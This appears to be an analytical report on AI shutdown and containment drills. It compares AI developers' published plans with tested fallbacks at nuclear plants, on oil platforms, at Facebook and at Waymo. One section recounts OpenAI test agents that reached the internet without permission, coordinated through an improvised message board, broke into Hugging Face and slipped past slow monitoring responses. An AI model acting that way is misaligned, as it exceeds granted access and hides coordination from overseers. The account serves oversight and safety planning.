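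AI developers' safety policies are often worded too loosely to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against a list of risk management practices. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The assessors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They are more concerned that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

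These promises appear to have weakened since. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on commitments to pause. It also says it is unclear which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of the executives. In an emergency, staff could lose several minutes finding out who has that authority.

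### Guidelight's scores for containment plans

In 2026, the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards looked for published plans to contain a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight wanted such a plan to state which permissions the company would revoke, who could keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company would take the model offline. These items come close to describing a shutdown procedure, but they don't include the fallback.

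Guidelight scored five companies on six practices from its own standard, using only public material. The practices included monitoring, pausing work after a rise in flagged behaviour, and outside review. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* gives the overall grades as C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D+ for Google, D− for xAI and F for Meta.

Anthropic and OpenAI received the same overall grade, but the order changes for containment plans alone. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic tied with Meta for last place, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). OpenAI earned its score mainly by pausing or stopping work after several incidents and describing the steps it would take before restarting. However, Guidelight found no formal public plan from OpenAI for handling future incidents.

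These scores measure disclosure, not whether a plan would work, and a company with a poor score may have an excellent plan that it hasn't published. OpenAI told TechCrunch, the news site that reported the scores, that it has a process for restricting permissions, suspending work or taking a model offline, and that it has used it. Google said the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta would not say whether it had one.

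Guidelight's founders, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, both used to work at OpenAI. Their organisation promotes the standard against which it scored the companies, and others might choose different practices. But the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier search. It found no public control plan at Anthropic or OpenAI in November 2025, only promises of safeguards once their models reached certain capabilities.

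Companies have a legal reason to disclose little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told TechCrunch that a company could be sued for misleading advertising if it broke a very specific public promise. For example, a company that promises a drill every March and misses one is easier to sue than a company that promises to "take appropriate steps". California's law on advanced AI, however, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Under both laws, developers could still publish documents like OpenAI's, which describe a response but don't show that anyone has practised it.

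### Should the law require drills?

Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents found no usable stop in about 80 per cent of them. The share of all AI systems that lack one is probably lower, because an AI that somebody stops in time may never cause an incident. The finding supports requiring stops more than it supports requiring drills, unless many of the systems had stops that did not work.

The case for drills depends more on hidden failures and on competition. A company that interrupts its service for a drill puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, so a voluntary promise is easy to drop when business is difficult. Adler told La Nación that such practices should not depend on the whims of whoever leads an organisation. A legal duty would apply the same requirement to every large company. It would also weaken the legal argument for keeping policies vague, because a company would gain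 nothing by omitting a drill it had to hold anyway.

The most obvious objection to a full shutdown drill is disruption. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity for companies that rely on a model the government could order offline, and a full drill would cause them the same problem, if only for a few minutes. Developers could reduce the disruption by warning customers or by cutting off one data centre at a time, but a test on one data centre may miss a login service that all of them share. Starting with a developer's own internal agents would make sense, because stopping them mainly inconveniences the developer.

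But a drill that customers know about could also help them. A hospital might discover at a quiet time, rather than during an outage, that its fallback is faulty and it can't work without its AI supplier. I suspect that most customers would still be reluctant to take part before others had done so.

Security specialists could raise the harder objection that a stop is itself a target for attack. An outsider who triggered the pumping station's stop could cut off a town's water, and a forged government order might take down a model that millions of people use. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't say how a company should check that an order is genuine. An attacker could also disable the stop before an emergency. La Nación reports Guidelight's concern that companies have too few measures to keep a misbehaving AI from disabling their systems.

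Most of this risk comes from having a stop at all, so it is only partly an argument against testing. Drills add some risk because more people need access to the controls, and a published report of a failed drill shows attackers the system's weaknesses. The usual defences also have drawbacks. If the station required a second person to approve every stop, a three-minute wait for approval would be enough to make the tank overflow. A good fallback helps more, because a malicious stop does little harm if something else takes over the pumps immediately. Regulators could also receive the full results in confidence and publish only the date, the scope and whether the company passed.

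Some people will think it too early to fix the details of a drill in law. Nobody has agreed on a pass mark for stopping a large AI service, and a poor test could become the only one that companies hold. One way to avoid this is to follow the chemical rule, which requires tests but leaves the interval to engineering practice. That practice can improve without a new law, but this approach only works if there is a body of good practice to refer to.

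The industry may try to define that practice itself. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Such a body could set a common drill faster than Congress. But it would depend on the companies whose drills it might have to mark as failed, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited until the experiment changed that.

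## How have tested fallbacks performed in real emergencies?

A common drill is useful only if the people and equipment that pass it also cope with real emergencies. Accident reports are a poor way to check this, because investigators mostly write them about failures. Suppose fallbacks worked in 990 of 1,000 emergencies. If all ten failures led to a published report but only one in 100 successes did, readers would see about ten of each and might conclude that fallbacks work half the time. A fair estimate needs a record of every emergency in which a fallback was needed, including those that ended without an accident.

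### Diesel generators at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants keep such a record for their emergency diesel generators. When a plant loses its normal power supply, these generators must start, power the safety equipment and run until normal power returns. Over 95 per cent of the demands on them are tests, so engineers have worried that the published failure rates may not predict what happens in an emergency. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Ma (2023) compared those rates with the generators' performance in real demands at 95 plants from 2003 to 2022.

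| What the generator had to do | Real demands | Failures | Failures expected | Highest plausible rate, relative to the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 starts | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Take the load and run for an hour | 347 attempts | 1 | 1.1 | 4.1 times |
| Keep running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 | 1.5 times |

The generators did slightly better in real emergencies than the published rates predicted, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The last column, which uses the same 95 per cent confidence as the zero-failure bound, shows that 20 years of data rule out a large gap between tests and emergencies but not a modest one. If generators were twice as likely to fail to start in an emergency as in a test, there would still be a 7 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 597 starts.

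Real emergencies also last longer than tests. In the real demands, generators ran for an average of about 15 hours after the first hour, compared with a little over two across all loaded runs from 2013 to 2019, most of which were tests. At the published failure rates, a generator has about a 0.8 per cent chance of failing during a run of typical test length and about a 2.4 per cent chance in a typical emergency, only because it runs for longer. For the same reason, a ten-minute drill does not show that a backup controller can run the pumping station all weekend.

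A generator can also be out of service when the emergency begins. While the reactor is running, the average generator is unavailable about 1.5 per cent of the time because of testing, maintenance or repairs, which is almost seven times its chance of failing to start. Only about one failure in 15 was recoverable, so relying on a quick repair is no substitute for having a second generator.

Average failure rates can hide unreliable generators. Seven generators from two manufacturers failed 63 times in tests and real demands combined, when industry average rates would have predicted about 21 failures. The study also leaves out the sequencer, which connects equipment to the generator in the right order, and the ventilation of the generator room, so its results apply to generators but not to a plant's whole emergency power supply.

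### Safety valves on Norwegian oil platforms

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects the results of routine tests on equipment meant to prevent a leak from becoming a disaster. Each installation counts equally in the averages below, however many tests it ran.

| Equipment | Tests per installation in 2025 | Failed in 2025 | Failed, long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
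| Fire detectors | 452 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 238 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leaking once closed | 7 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 86 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Blowout preventers | 146 | 0.6% | 1.0% | None |

The riser valves shut off the pipes that carry oil and gas to and from an installation. Based on three-year averages, they have missed the industry's norm for closing every year since 2011, while fire and gas detectors have consistently met theirs. An installation needs both to work, because detecting gas is of limited use if the valve then stays open.

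The figures also show that an installation can learn little from one year of its own tests. In 2025, 6 of the 70 installations that tested whether their riser valves close had a failure rate above the norm, but 30 did when results were averaged over the years since 2007. An installation that runs 12 tests a year and whose valves fail 2 per cent of the time, twice the norm, has a 78 per cent chance of passing them all in a given year. Pooling results across installations and years reveals the problem.

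These are test results, so they don't show how the valves respond to a real leak. Norwegian process areas had only five hydrocarbon leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms a second in 2025, compared with roughly 840 test closures of riser valves. The tests are also informative only if companies carry them out, and Havtil's figures show that several installations fell behind their own schedules for safety-critical preventive maintenance.

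The Norwegian and American records cover standard equipment facing demands that engineers anticipated. The four emergencies below were harder and are not a representative sample.

### Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed that can close the well. One of these valves, the blind shear ram, is meant to cut the drill pipe with its blades and seal the well.

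An automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the ram if an explosion cut the rig off. It acted when the blowout preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Either of two control units, known as the blue and yellow pods, could trigger the ram. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four was meant to be enough to trigger it.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) concludes that the blue pod was useless before the accident began. Faulty wiring had probably given it a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. It therefore ran on its emergency battery while it waited for hydraulic pressure to drop too, and the battery went flat.

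The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. The valve that triggered the ram had two electromagnetic coils, either of which could open it. Someone had wired them so that their magnetic fields cancelled out when both were on. But a second battery had failed, which probably left only one coil working, so the valve could still open. The CSB described this as two failures that happened to cancel each other out. A technician who had replaced the flat battery without checking the wiring would have disabled the yellow pod.

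At the time, neither American regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required testing the deadman. The CSB says that neither pod's wiring could have passed the manufacturer's factory tests, and it does not know when or how the blue pod's wires got that way. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring fault. Crews used that valve in normal drilling, yet the daily reports mention no problem with the equipment it controlled. Even regular use can fail to reveal a fault if the equipment can work another way.

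Testing was difficult even after the accident. In the first round of forensic tests, investigators thought that switches on their test equipment let them turn on one coil or both. In the second round, they found that the switches did the opposite, so they had to reinterpret the earlier results.

According to the CSB, the ram probably closed on the night of the accident, but it could not seal the well because the drill pipe had bent and was off-centre. The crew had closed another valve at about 9:47 p.m., two minutes before the first explosion. This briefly stopped the flow but also created a pressure difference that probably buckled the pipe. The ram was not designed to cut a pipe in that position, so it punctured the pipe instead, and the well began to flow again.

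If this account is right, repairing every wiring fault and battery would not have sealed the well. The system would have passed a deadman test with a straight pipe or no pipe. Other investigators have proposed different sequences of events, including one in which the ram did not close until 22 April, when an underwater vehicle triggered a separate system. The CSB considers its own account the most likely but says the evidence does not rule out all the others.

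The crew also acted late. The CSB's simulation suggests that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 p.m. and that there were strong signs of this by 9:09. The crew first tried to close the well at about 9:43, using a rubber seal that failed to stop the flow. The deadman was a last resort, and by the time it was needed, conditions in the well were worse than any it was designed for.

American rules now require tests of the deadman, but the CSB warned in 2014 that these tests could still miss faults like those on Deepwater Horizon.

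### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook had rehearsed failures more thoroughly than most companies, using "storm drills" that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test whether the rest of its systems kept working. On 4 October 2021, all its data centres lost their connections at once. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, explains that commands issued during routine maintenance had disrupted the backbone, the network that links the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours.

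Two safeguards contributed to the outage. An audit tool should have blocked the commands, but it had a bug. Then Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its services, lost contact with the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that led to them. This is sensible when one site loses its connection, because users can then go to another. But every site had lost its connection, so the safeguard removed Facebook from the internet. Communications of the ACM quotes Facebook's statement that the name servers were still working but nobody could reach them.

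The failure also disabled remote access, so engineers had to travel to the data centres and get past strict physical security before they could restore the backbone, according to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*. A regional drill would not have revealed this problem if engineers could still log in through another region.

Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it had never run a storm drill that simulated the loss of the backbone, and its drills had not prepared staff for getting access to the equipment. It still credited the drills with helping the recovery. Engineers had practised bringing services back gradually, because a sudden return of all the traffic could have caused new failures, and there were no further system-wide failures during the restart.

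A live drill of losing the backbone would have been hard to justify, since it could have caused the outage it was meant to prevent. Facebook could have simulated the loss or cut off a small copy of the network. More simply, it could have held a tabletop exercise on how engineers would log in if the backbone were down.

The company, now called Meta, has since made its drills harder in another way. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) introduces tests in which a data centre loses power without warning. The company's established methods for handling disasters already worked well with a few hours' notice, which it often has before a hurricane. A fallback that depends on that notice could pass every drill announced in advance and still fail in a sudden power cut.

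### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

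Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars could recognise an unlit traffic light and the remote staff could answer a request, but the system lacked the capacity for this larger outage.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, hardly any cars wait. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would pass both before and during the power cut.

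Waymo can hire more workers, shorten each check or reduce the number of requests. It chose mainly to reduce requests, and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This eases the load on staff but leaves more decisions to the car's software, so the change needs its own tests, including at junctions where other drivers don't take turns.

The incident also shows that a safe state for one machine may not be safe for a fleet. One taxi that stops and waits for help is a nuisance, but dozens can block an ambulance. A company that plans to stop its whole fleet at once needs to test where all the cars will go.

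### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is mainly a case of late detection and late decisions. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists when the warnings and responses occurred.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described |
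| 27 June | An alert reports agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that stopping is not required |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service fails; responders find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July |
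| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence links the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks the test entirely and removes further access |
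| 23 July | | Staff report that all work using the model family has stopped |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops training and running the main model involved, and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family | They shut it down |

The monitoring tools raised an alert two weeks before the breach. By 27 June, responders had worked out that the agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the run continued. OpenAI says that when it repaired the service in early July, the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

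The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise with hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so an alert about it is weak evidence of a real problem. But stopping would have caused little disruption, since no customer depended on the test and a halted test needs no backup controller. Even weak evidence can justify stopping in those conditions. For Knight Capital's staff, stopping would have been much more expensive.

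Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, removed the shared credentials and rebuilt the service. These repairs did not remove the cause of the emergency, because the agents still had tasks that pushed them to look for a way out. The agents reached the internet again within about a day. A restart rule could have required someone to explain why the agents had broken in, and then to watch the first runs closely.

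The response was slow by the standard OpenAI later adopted. The first stops came more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, whereas the new rule allows 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm. Confirming the stop took even longer. The version was found on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped.

OpenAI's report mentions no shutdown drill before the incident, though the company may have held one without disclosing it. OpenAI says it is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of test, agent or task, and a way to end a test automatically if the staff who are paged don't respond quickly. It also plans to define who can decide to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. These changes are sensible, and a drill could have revealed the need for most of them. For example,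 if staff had been ordered to stop every copy of one model, and an independent search had then checked for copies still running, the drill might have found the forgotten version before the incident.

### Five kinds of gap

Each of these emergencies exposed a gap between what people had tested and what they needed. Some exposed several.

| Kind of gap | Clearest example | A test that might have revealed it |
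|---|---|---|
| Untested function | Deepwater Horizon's deadman, which no rule required anyone to test | Cut the power, communications and hydraulic pressure, and see whether the ram closes |
| Hidden fault | The wiring and batteries in its two control pods | Test each pod alone on its own battery, using each coil separately and then both |
| Narrower test conditions | Facebook's drills, which took out a region but never the backbone | Simulate the loss of the backbone, including engineers' remote access |
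| Insufficient capacity | Waymo's remote staff, who could answer some cars but not all of them | Send as many requests as a citywide power cut would cause |
| Late decision | OpenAI's hacking tests, which continued after the alert of 27 June | Give on-call staff an ambiguous alert and time their decision |

Buncefield's red button belongs in the first row, Salem's jammed breakers in the second and Knight Capital in the last.

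More frequent testing would help mainly with the second kind of gap. Running Facebook's regional drill monthly would still not have tested the backbone. Closing the first kind of gap requires listing every function the shutdown depends on and checking that each has a test. The third and fourth kinds require harder tests. Late decisions are best tested with unannounced drills.

One weakness of this classification is that almost any disaster can be described afterwards as a missing test. To anticipate the Deepwater Horizon failure, a tester would have had to think of a pipe that bent because the crew had successfully closed another valve. Nobody can test every such combination. It is more realistic to look for fallbacks that fail for different reasons, and to shut the system down earlier, while conditions are still close to those tested.

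Parts of the response worked in all four cases. The crew on Deepwater Horizon sealed the well for a few minutes, Facebook's staff restarted its services without a second collapse, and most of Waymo's crossings seem to have gone smoothly. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. The 597 successful generator starts received far less publicity than any of these emergencies.

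### From diesel engines to AI

The generator data is good evidence that the physical parts of an AI shutdown, such as a relay that cuts the pumps' power, will work reliably if the station tests them under realistic conditions. At a data centre, however, a reliable backup generator can prevent a shutdown, because it will keep the AI running after an operator has cut the mains supply.

The evidence transfers less well to software. American nuclear plants have more than 230 emergency generators, many of which have changed little in decades, so engineers can combine their records. An AI developer's shutdown software may be unique, and an update can make its earlier results irrelevant.

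The generators also start automatically when the voltage drops, so their record does not show whether people decide in time. Unlike Waymo's cars, they do not compete for a person's attention. In the two cases that involved AI, the weak points were staff capacity and judgement, which failure rates for valves or engines cannot predict.

AI companies could copy this method by recording real demands separately from drills and checking whether the fallback does equally well in both. If a fallback fails in 1 per cent of drills, it would take 149 real emergencies without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in less than 2 per cent of emergencies. No company should want to have that many emergencies itself, and the nuclear industry needed 95 plants and 20 years to collect 597 starts. AI companies would therefore have to pool their records, including those of emergencies that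 ended well.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a demand. For a generator, it is a loss of voltage, which an instrument records whether or not the engine starts. For OpenAI's agents, it is less clear whether the first demand came on 26 May, 27 June or 19 July. If a company counts only the times somebody ordered a stop, its record omits every warning that staff wrongly dismissed, and the fallback looks better than it is. A shared record should therefore include every serious alert, what staff decided, and what the agents did next.
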